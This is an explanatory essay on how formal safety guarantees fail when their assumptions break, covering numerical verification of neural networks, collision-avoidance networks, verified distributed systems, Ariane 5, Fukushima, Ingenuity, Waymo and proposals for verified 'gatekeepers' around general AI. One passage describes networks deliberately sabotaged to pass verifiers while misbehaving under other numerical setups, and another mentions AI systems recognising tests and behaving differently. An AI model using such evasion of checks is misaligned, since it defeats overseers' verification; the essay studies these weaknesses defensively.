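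Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact function, from practical soundness, which concerns the numbers the deployed machine produces. They prove that interval bounds computed in one order of addition can miss a result obtained in another, even if the verifier allows for its own rounding. To test this, they hid components in a digit classifier to change its answers when the precision or order of operations changed. The same network could then score 98.11% on one setup and 0.11% on another.

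They ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on the sabotaged networks. All ten detected the easiest change of order, four detected a harder one, and none detected the hardest one or the change of precision. The hardest change never took effect in the eight environments they tried, but they argue that a verifier should cover it because it is hard to list every order a complex system might use. The experiment has little relevance to unsabotaged networks, whose rounding errors are usually tiny. It matters most to a buyer who relies on a verifier when deciding whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

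If the machine always adds in the same known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding, interval bounds are sound for the machine as well. The guarantee then also depends on the hardware and software settings, so a library update can invalidate a proof even if the weights stay the same. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies another approach, which is to verify the program that runs the network. Earlier attempts at this had mixed results.

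The 2026 competition faced the same problem when judging counterexamples. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance in the constraints, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. Under the new rules, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample may be valid in one implementation and invalid in another.

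### Input ranges in aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, issues advice on when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its original table of advice took up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the operating ranges as distances up to 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), angles covering the full circle, and speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft itself and up to 1,200 for the other aircraft.

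Engineers can judge these ranges much more easily than a limit of 8/255 per pixel. An aircraft's sensor readings can be used to check whether an encounter lies within them, and a proof can cover whole regions instead of small balls around recorded examples. *Reluplex* proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. For 35 networks, it refuted the property that this advice never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, so the error was in the requirement rather than the input set.

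Sensible advice for each input does not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart, because the advice changes their positions a second later and therefore the next input. Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided positions, headings and speeds into small cells, calculated which cells could lead to a collision one second later, and ran the networks to check whether they would give the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier cell remained or the path reached the edge of the operating range.

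Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to advice and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They still found cases where the original prototype networks led to collisions, although *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) had reported that the compressed system performed as well as the table in simulation. When they set tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they proved that a version with rounded inputs was safe. That proof doesn't cover noisy sensors, late turns or an intruder that changes course.

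*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two complete systems, but both were simplified open-source stand-ins for ACAS X. A more recent design, in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), keeps the original table's entries for every region in which the verifier cannot confirm the network's behaviour. The system checks these regions first and uses the network only if the input lies outside them. This protects against errors that the network introduces but not against errors in the table, which engineers optimised for a particular model of how aircraft move.

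## Documented failures outside the assumed conditions

In most of the failures described so far, researchers chose how to break an assumption and observed the result. Investigations or news reports document the five cases below, in which assumptions failed without anyone planning it.

| Case | Formal proof | Learned component | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems (studied in 2017) | yes | no | how networks, disks and tools behave |
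| Ariane 501 rocket (1996) | no | no | the range of a number related to horizontal velocity |
| Fukushima Daiichi power station (2011) | no | no | the height of the largest tsunami |
| Ingenuity Mars helicopter (2024) | none reported | no | visible texture on the ground |
| Waymo's self-driving cars (2026) | none published | yes | that the cars recognise a closed road |

None of these five cases combines a proof with a learned component. The closest evidence about learned systems with proofs comes from experiments, such as the unsafe SafeOpt runs, the rounding errors in verified networks, and the fan experiment by Fisac and colleagues. But the engineers in the five cases had to make the same kind of choice as the cart's designer, and most of the records show how they made it.

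### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs a service on several servers that keep copies of the same data, so the service continues if one fails. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read and tested the code, spent more than eight months searching for protocol errors, and found 16 bugs.

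| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | a repeated message overwrote newer data |
| Specification | 2 | a check on a client program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | a build tool reported success after the prover crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

(One sentence of the paper mentions four tool bugs, but it lists only three.) The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. It is usually a few hundred lines long, and the proof assumes that it works.

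Chapar's developers used a published algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but their servers exchanged updates over UDP, which may drop, repeat or reorder messages. If UDP delivered an old update twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data. If it lost an update, clients of the receiving server never saw it and could miss later ones too. Verdi's developers assumed that a crash could not interrupt a series of disk operations. After every 1,000 events, the server replaced its saved copy of the data. It erased the old copy before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

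Evidence against these assumptions was available in advance, since UDP's faults and interrupted disk writes are well known. One bug was harder to foresee because it came from undocumented behavior in a library function, which kept part of any message too long to send and could attach it to the next message. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that repeats messages, interrupts disk writes and runs other checks. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it after finding those bugs, so it might do less well on a new system.

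When the assumptions failed, servers often stopped working. Nine of the 11 shim bugs could make a server crash or hang, and several made it return wrong data. In Verdi, a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind could crash the server helping it catch up. The function that caused the crash came from verified code, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

In the released version of IronFleet, the prover crashed because it came with incompatible libraries. The build tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early and missed the crash message, so it reported success for any program, including one that asserted a false statement. IronFleet's specification was also weaker than users might expect. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that recognises repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification.

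The developers confirmed the problems, although IronFleet's developers did not consider the missing requirement a bug. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds whenever the network has the properties they assumed. In Li and colleagues' terms, the abstract guarantee was true but the operational guarantee failed because the assumption connecting them was false.

The verified protocols appear to have been correct, whereas a year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems have many more features and users. The case also suggests that the code around a proof needs testing, as do the sensors, drivers and libraries around a neural network. It is less informative about distribution shift, because engineers can look up what UDP may do to a message, but no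 manual lists every way a warehouse floor may push a cart.

### A number carried over from Ariane 4

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and motion. Its software failed to convert a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer because the value was too large for that format, which holds whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

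Engineers had analysed every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

That reasoning held for the horizontal variable on Ariane 4, which used much the same software and never had this failure. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the variable had grown in proportion to velocity, even a fourfold margin on Ariane 4 would have been too small. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the system's specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

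The calculation aligned the system before launch and served no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4, it continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

The system's response to an otherwise harmless error in an unnecessary calculation destroyed the rocket. The specification required the unit to shut down after any error, because the designers were planning for random hardware faults and expected a backup to take over. The backup ran the same software and had shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the force of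 the air tore the rocket apart.

Engineers could have found the problem on the ground by feeding the unit simulated signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory. They had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight. In 1992 they decided to use software substitutes instead, because they considered the units already fully qualified and doubted that the test equipment could produce precise enough signals. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought that testing the complete system mattered more than precision. After the accident, a simulation with the real software and trajectory reproduced the failure.

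The Ariane 5 failure involved neither a proof nor a learned system, but a proof can also rely on a bound inherited from an earlier system. Proving that the conversion never fails would have required a limit on horizontal velocity. If engineers had used the limit for Ariane 4, they would have obtained a correct proof that did not apply to Ariane 5. They would at least have had to write the limit down, and a reviewer could then have compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory.

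### The design tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied to build the Fukushima Daiichi power station in the 1960s, engineers commonly used historical records to choose the tsunami a plant should be designed to withstand. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), TEPCO used the 1960 tsunami from Chile, which a tide gauge 50 kilometres south of the site had recorded at 3.122 metres above the local reference level. TEPCO placed the seawater pumps at 4 metres and the buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres.

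The record for that stretch of coast covered only a few hundred years and contained no large earthquake in the ocean trench directly offshore, although tsunamis farther north had reached 38 metres. If a record covers 400 years and the largest waves of each year are exchangeable, the chance that the next 40 years will bring a wave larger than any on record is 40/440, or about 9%. The IAEA thinks the design should have considered the kind of event that occurs once in 10,000 years on average, which has only a 0.4% chance of occurring in 40 years.

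TEPCO recalculated the height several times.

| Year | Basis | Height, metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | tide record from 1960 | 3.1 |
| 2002 | method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 |
| 2008 | trial with a large earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4 to 10.2 at the units, up to 15.7 elsewhere on the site |
| 2008–2009 | trial based on an earthquake in the year 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| 2009 | 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 |
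| 2011 | actual tsunami | 13.1, with flooding up to 15.5 |

The 2002 method varied the position and angle of possible earthquakes, and TEPCO simulated 145 scenarios. None included an earthquake in the trench facing the plant. According to TEPCO, a national research body warned that same year that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench. The 2008 trial applied that warning.

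TEPCO raised equipment at the seawater pumps in response to the 5.7- and 6.1-metre estimates but took no interim measures against the higher ones. Its reasons were that no large earthquake off Fukushima was on record, that the standard method did not include one, and that other institutions had also left it out. It also wanted more research on the 869 earthquake. In 2009 TEPCO asked the engineering society to review the assumed earthquake locations, and in August 2010 it set up a working group on tsunami protection. The regulator had not asked for the tsunami recalculations and did not review them. It expected a formal tsunami evaluation by 2016.

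On 11 March 2011 the tsunami disabled the seawater pumps, and the emergency diesel generators failed immediately afterwards. The staff could not cool the reactors during the prolonged blackout that followed. The earthquake that caused the tsunami had also lowered the ground at the site by about 0.66 metres.

The trial figure of 15.7 metres is close to the 15.5 metres reached in 2011, but partly by luck. The trial assumed a smaller earthquake and underestimated the wave in front of the reactors. In 2011, waves from different parts of the rupture reached the plant together and reinforced one another, which nobody had foreseen. Even so, both trials put the water well above the pumps, and the 2008 trial put it above the ground on which the reactor buildings stood.

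TEPCO had no formal proof and no learned component, but its choice of design height closely resembles setting W to the largest of the cart's 200 readings. The case is therefore good evidence about bounds based on short records. Better proofs about the pumps would not have corrected the assumption about the height of the sea.

### Ingenuity over sand

Ingenuity, a small helicopter on Mars, estimated its motion by tracking pebbles and other surface features with a downward-facing camera. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), engineers designed this system for flat ground with plenty of texture. That was enough for the planned mission of up to five test flights in 30 days. But Ingenuity made 72 flights over almost three years, and by the last one it had reached steep, nearly featureless sand ripples.

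The final flight, on 18 January 2024, was supposed to be a vertical hop to 12 metres and back. Even on a short hop, the helicopter needed a good estimate of its velocity to land. About 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. Twelve seconds later the helicopter was on the ground. It had probably landed with a high sideways velocity, and the impact on a slope made it pitch and roll until the forces snapped all four rotor blades.

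Investigators had no black box or witness and describe this as the most likely scenario. At a meeting covered by SpaceNews, Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that steep local slopes may have contributed to the navigation problem.

The operators knew that smooth ground was difficult. A picture NASA published from Flight 70, a month earlier, showed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand the helicopter had ever crossed. The helicopter survived that flight. But flights over pebbles reveal little about the risk over sand. The 71 flights without a loss would have shown with 95% confidence that the risk per flight was below 4.1% only if all flights had been alike.

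Operating Ingenuity outside the assumed conditions was reasonable because it was a technology demonstration that had already far exceeded its goals, and only the helicopter was at risk. The same decision would need much stronger evidence if a failure could injure people.

Ingenuity used a conventional feature-tracking algorithm rather than a trained network, and the published accounts mention no formal proof. For learned systems, the case is most relevant to sensing. A neural network might have made better use of faint texture, but no method can recover information the camera did not capture, so a proof that assumed a maximum error in the velocity estimate would have stopped applying over the sand.

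### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a freeway construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April, according to a recall report described by Neowin. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. In some of those seven, the software failed to recognise the construction zone properly, and in others it prioritised avoiding other hazards.

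Companies define the roads, weather and other conditions in which their cars may drive themselves. A rule that excludes closed roads works only if the car can recognise a closure, so Waymo was presumably relying on its cars to do that. The company has not published how it tested this ability before opening its freeway service. The US road safety regulator said the cars could drive through a closed construction zone, which is outside the assumed conditions, and continue at speed.

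Waymo first suspended freeway driving in Phoenix and then, in May, paused its freeway service. It said it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software" (SFist, 2026). It also recalled more than 3,800 vehicles, according to ABC7 News. The cars later returned to freeways, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* cites repeated entries into active work zones and a video of a car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic. The restriction applies to Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo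 Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* explains that it remains in force until Waymo corrects the problems.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban did not apply (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continued.

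By November the company had known about the problem with construction zones for almost seven months and had already paused the service once. The public record does not show whether the later incidents repeated the earlier fault or had a new cause. If the cause was new, the revised software could have passed tests on the April and May closures even though those tests did not cover the next kind of closure.

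This is the only one of the five cases with learned components, but it supports only limited conclusions about learning because the fault might have been in a trained perception model, a map or a hand-written priority rule. The case does illustrate a gap that Li and colleagues found in published guarantees, which rarely included assumptions about perception. A planner could be proven never to enter a lane marked as closed in its input, and the proof would still be correct if the car drove into a closed lane that its perception software had marked as open.

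### Inherited sets and short records

In the Ariane, Chapar and Ingenuity cases, the assumption was sound in its original setting, and the mistake or risk came from using it elsewhere. Ariane 4 could not reach the critical value, the published algorithm was correct for reliable networks, and Ingenuity's first landing area had enough pebbles.

The cart's software could fail the same way. If the company installs it on a cart that drives twice as fast, each bump may push the cart further off the line, but rerunning the verifier won't reveal the problem because the proof still uses W = 0.15. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended listing every implicit assumption the flight software makes about values from other equipment and checking it against that equipment's limits. For the cart, that would mean recording the speed at which the operators measured the pushes.

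The assumption at Fukushima was weak from the start because it was based on a gap in the earthquake record. The absence of large earthquakes from a record is evidence that they don't occur there only if the record is long enough that one would probably have appeared. The cart's log has a similar gap because it contains no readings from a wet floor.

Better data from the same source doesn't solve this problem. In 2009, more precise seabed and tide data changed TEPCO's estimate of tsunami height by only 0.4 metres, while a different assumption about where earthquakes occur had added several metres.

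### Warnings and what they cost to act on

The warnings differed in strength. Waymo had direct evidence from its own cars. TEPCO had calculations that relied on a disputed earthquake model. Ingenuity's team knew about a general weakness but had recently flown successfully over similar ground. Ariane's engineers had no warning from operation because the software had worked on every earlier flight, although anyone who compared the trajectories could have found the problem.

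Warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. TEPCO's 2007 calculations, based on scenarios from two local governments, gave tsunami heights of only about 5 metres, and nobody would remember the trial calculations that gave greater heights if the earthquake had not happened. Engineers can't redesign a plant after every alarming calculation, but while they investigate, they can ask whether a partial measure would cost little compared with the possible harm.

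The operator of the Tokai Daini power station, farther south, acted on a plausible scenario before anyone knew whether it was right. Its 2002 tsunami estimate was 4.9 metres. When the local government published a scenario that implied 5.7 metres, the operator raised the wall around the seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there, above the old estimate and below the new one.

### Abrupt failures and shared backups

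The earthquake and tsunami both exceeded Fukushima Daiichi's design limits, with very different results. The shaking was stronger than the revised design values at three reactors, by as much as 26% at one, but did no serious damage to plant safety. Japanese engineers had used several methods to design for earthquakes and adopted the most cautious result. Flooding has what the IAEA calls "cliff edge effects", because a little water above the threshold can enter a building and disable everything inside. A margin expressed only as a percentage of the design value would not show this difference.

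Backups did not help when the cause of the failure also affected them. Both of Ariane's reference units ran the same software, and at Fukushima the flood disabled both the pumps and the generators. For the cart, a second sensor of the same type might detect a broken wire but not a layer of water that makes both sensors give wrong readings.

Neither shutting down nor carrying on is always safer, and the right response depends on whether the system can still reach a safe state. Ariane's units shut down although they could have continued with their best estimates, and the Board recommended that sensors keep sending such data. Waymo's cars should have slowed down but carried on. Ingenuity had no good option once it was in the air, because landing required the information it had lost.

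### Failures and the cases nobody writes up

Investigators write reports about crashes, not about rocket flights in which every value fit in 16 bits. Because an assumption failed in every case collected here, these cases can't show how often assumptions fail in general or how often a failed assumption leads to harm.

Engineers at the Onagawa power station, 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi, also underestimated the height of the 2011 tsunami, but only Fukushima Daiichi had a severe accident. As at Fukushima, the first estimate for Onagawa came from a historical survey, which gave a height of 2 to 3 metres. The engineers later raised it to 9.1 metres and then to 13.6. The tsunami reached 13.8 metres, but Onagawa's main buildings stood on ground at 14.8 metres, and the operating reactors shut down safely.

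Fonseca and colleagues describe a less selective comparison for verified software. An earlier study tested 11 compilers, programs that translate code into machine instructions, and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven were in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof. The researchers concluded that verification reduces bugs but does not replace testing. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys verified software already in use, which creates the opposite bias because it leaves out projects that failed before deployment.

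Waymo reports that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers. That is compatible with poor behaviour at closed freeways, since closures account for very few of the miles the cars drive.

A better record would include every known violation of an assumption, whether or not it caused harm. Suppose the cart's maker sells it to 50 warehouses. In ten of them some pushes exceed 0.15 metres, and in one of those ten the cart hits the shelves. An accident report would cover only the warehouse with the collision. The full record would show that the assumption was false in a fifth of the warehouses, and that nine of those had no accident to prompt an investigation.

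## Guarantees proposed for general AI systems

A general AI system is harder to model than the cart, which has one job and a motion its designer can describe in one equation. The system may write software, advise a patient and plan deliveries, and it affects the world through people and computers that nobody has modelled. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) still propose formal guarantees for such systems. They argue that testing can find unsafe behaviour but can't show that none remains, especially if a system can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

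### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of an injury. The verifier checks the system, or one of its outputs, against the specification and produces a proof or a bound that others can check. The AI system itself can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only after they pass verification.

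Suppose an AI system proposes new steering settings for the cart. The world model is the cart's equation with pushes of up to 0.15 metres, and the specification requires the error to stay below 1 metre. The verifier approves a setting that removes 20% of the error per step, since the worst error is then 0.75 metres. It rejects one that removes 10%, since the error could then reach 1.5 metres.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, even if they were written with the help of machine learning, and models proven to be faithful simplifications of physical law rank higher still. The highest level uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. One system can combine several levels, such as a rigorous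 model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

Developers usually train world models to predict rather than to support safety guarantees. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that such models often leave out the operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety limits that engineers need for a safety argument. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility but not show how a particular car's safety changes as visibility gets worse.

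### Probabilities and sets of probabilities

Engineers who have tested a brake thousands of times can give a probability that it will fail. Knightian uncertainty, a term that comes from the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which nobody can justify any particular probabilities. The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows for both. For a state s and an action a, the world model returns

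m(s, a) = a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.

The model is an ordinary probabilistic one if the set contains a single distribution. A set of several distributions is called an ambiguity set, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, so their world model may list what a person might do without assigning a probability to each choice.

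Suppose workers sometimes step in front of the cart, and it hits them only if its brake fails, which happens once in 1,000 stops. If workers step out at 2% of meetings, the probability of a collision is 0.00002 per meeting. But they may step out more often once they learn that the cart stops for them. (Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people will drive more aggressively around self-driving cars.) If the model allows any probability from 0 to 1 that a worker steps out, the guaranteed limit is 0.001 per meeting, and it holds whatever the workers learn.

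The second model's caution weakens the guarantee. Over 1,000 meetings, the probability of at least one collision is about 2% under the first model, but the second guarantees only that it is at most 63%. If the second model also allows workers to step out closer than the cart's stopping distance, a collision is certain in the worst case, and the verifier can approve only a cart that stands still.

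The whole model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proven safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a system that makes one decision per second, 99% confidence over a year requires an ε of about 3 in 10 billion. Engineers would need about 300 years of operation without a model error to establish such a low rate with 95% confidence from experience alone, assuming each second is independent.

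### The case against strong guarantees

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as part of a wider portfolio but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim".

1. A proof shows what follows from a model, so a guarantee about the world is only as strong as the evidence for its model.
2. The gravest dangers from AI, such as engineered viruses and mass manipulation, involve living bodies, human minds or open computer networks.
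3. Nobody has an adequate model of these, or the measurements needed to set one up.
4. AI will not supply such models until it is already dangerous.
5. Formal verification therefore cannot provide strong guarantees against the gravest dangers in time.

Both sides accept the first premise, since Dalrymple and colleagues define every guarantee relative to a world model. The second premise is true of many dangers but not all. For example, an attacker may shut down a power station through a flaw in its software, and engineers can model software far better than they can model a human mind.

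The third premise is the most disputed. Critics point out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. This rules out an exact simulation of a person, but a guarantee may not need one, just as the cart's designer can bound the pushes without simulating the floor.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs to predict the outcome of one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan it might approve. The attacker's knowledge may also be encoded in a neural network in a form that no human can audit.

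Proponents of guarantees based on world models make a stronger argument when they say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make the resulting guarantee strong.

### Viruses, networks and cars

A safety guarantee for a narrow task may not need a model of biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof about that comparison needs no theory of disease. But someone might alter a dangerous sequence so that it matches nothing on the list and still has the same effect. A list of permitted sequences would prevent this, but it would also block research on new ones. With either list, a buyer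 must still establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

Defenders of the proposal suggest judging new sequences with a deliberately cautious model. A computer would check every protein of a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a patient. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a safety test. However, it is cautious only if the list of entry routes is complete and the predictions about each pair have reliable error bounds. It also leaves out other ways DNA can cause harm, for instance if someone inserts it directly into a cell's genome.

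A verifier that relies on a cautious model of an open network may block every action. Suppose an AI system is about to send a program to another company's server. Nobody has a complete model of that server, so a cautious model has to include undiscovered flaws that the program might exploit. Unless the model distinguishes harmful programs from harmless ones, the verifier has to block them all. Proving the server's own software secure would reduce the number of possible flaws, and this is a more promising use of formal methods than predicting the whole network.

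Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. In their example of a self-driving car, the backup makes weaker assumptions about the road and has to meet a more limited specification. This can work if the car detects the problem early enough, but a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may not detect the error. The approach works less well for medical advice, because the first sign of an error may be a patient's decline weeks later, when no backup can undo the treatment.

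Monitoring is useful even when the guarantee is real, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks its conditions. The objection from some critics that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless therefore fails.

As another safeguard, the proposal would approve a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. If ε is 0.001, the earlier formula guarantees safety with probability 37% over 1,000 steps and 99% over 10. But over a hundred consecutive approvals of 10 steps each, the guarantee is again 37%, unless each renewal also checks the model against new observations.

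### Bounding harm over many theories

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the proposal, favours keeping many possible world models, or theories, and bounding the probability of harm across them. In Dalrymple and colleagues' description of this approach, a large neural network learns to estimate the posterior probability P(T | D), the probability of theory T given the data D. The theory's prior probability is P(T).

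Ville's inequality, which limits false alarms in the betting monitors, also gives a bound of this kind. If the true theory is on the list, the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. The designer can therefore discard any theory that has fallen that far and use the most pessimistic of the rest:

P(harm | action) ≤ max of P(harm | action, T) over all T with P(T | D) ≥ δ P(T).

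With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step, and the observations need not be independent.

Suppose the cart's designer has two theories. If the floor is dry, a push of 0.2 metres or more occurs once in 10,000 steps, and if it is wet, once in 100. The designer gives the dry theory a prior of 90% and sets δ at 0.05. After 200 readings without such a push, the wet theory's posterior has fallen from 10% to 1.5%. Averaging the two theories would put the chance of a large push at the next step at 0.025%. The bound is still 1%, because the wet theory stays on the list until its posterior falls below 0.5%, which takes 312 readings in total without a large push.

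The bound holds only if the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. The size of that prior affects only how soon the bound becomes useful. If the dry theory is true but starts at 1% instead of 90%, it takes 759 quiet readings to discard the wet theory.

A theory that predicts a future change is harder to deal with. Suppose a third theory says the floor is dry now but will be wet next month. It fits past readings as well as the dry theory does, so no amount of dry-floor data can rule it out. If the designer includes it, the bound for next month stays at 1%. If the designer leaves it out and the floor does get wet, the list does not contain the true theory and the guarantee does not apply. The list of theories is therefore an assumed set that someone has to choose.

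The calculation also assumes accurate posteriors. Exact Bayesian calculation is usually impractical, so the approach uses a neural network to estimate them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect these estimates to approach the true values with more training and computation. Before then, the network may assign the true theory too low a probability, causing the designer to discard it.

### ARIA's programme in late 2026

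The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, supports this work with £59 million, according to its programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple launched the programme, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, now directs it. It originally aimed to show that AI could safely run physical systems under mathematical guarantees. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that this demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

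ARIA has since changed course. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) reports that in November 2025 ARIA stopped a planned strand of machine-learning research because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that strand to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

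ARIA says it made the move because AI has advanced faster than it expected, high-risk models have become openly available, and secure software is urgently needed. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Critics might instead see the move as a concession, since software is much easier to model than people or biology. There is also better evidence for guarantees about software. An American military research programme showed that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Such proofs hold only if the hardware behaves as described, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

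The programme still pursues the wider ambition in its theoretical work, which is due to end with the rest of the programme in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes research on representing different sources of uncertainty and on models conservative enough to include the real behaviour. Ammann wants a common modelling language that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. This would let a designer record that nobody knows how often workers will step in front of the cart, but the designer would still have to decide what else the workers might do.

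### Cheaper proofs

AI systems can now prove things much more easily. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

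AI systems have also become better at proving programs correct. Tegmark reports in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year. When AI had to write verified programs itself, it succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but in 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. A program of about 300 lines can check a finished proof, so people can trust a proof that is too long to read.

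The refuted hypothesis also shows that a proof can't protect against a false assumption. Many theorems assume the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard to solve. They remain correct as conditional statements, but the hypothesis is no longer a reason to believe that those problems are hard.

An engineer has to write the model and specification for a safety proof, whereas a mathematical conjecture already comes with an exact statement. Suppose a team spends 80 days proving a system safe and 20 days choosing and checking its assumptions. If AI cuts the proving to one day, choosing and checking the assumptions goes from 20% of the work to about 95%. Ammann also expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions that people have to audit.

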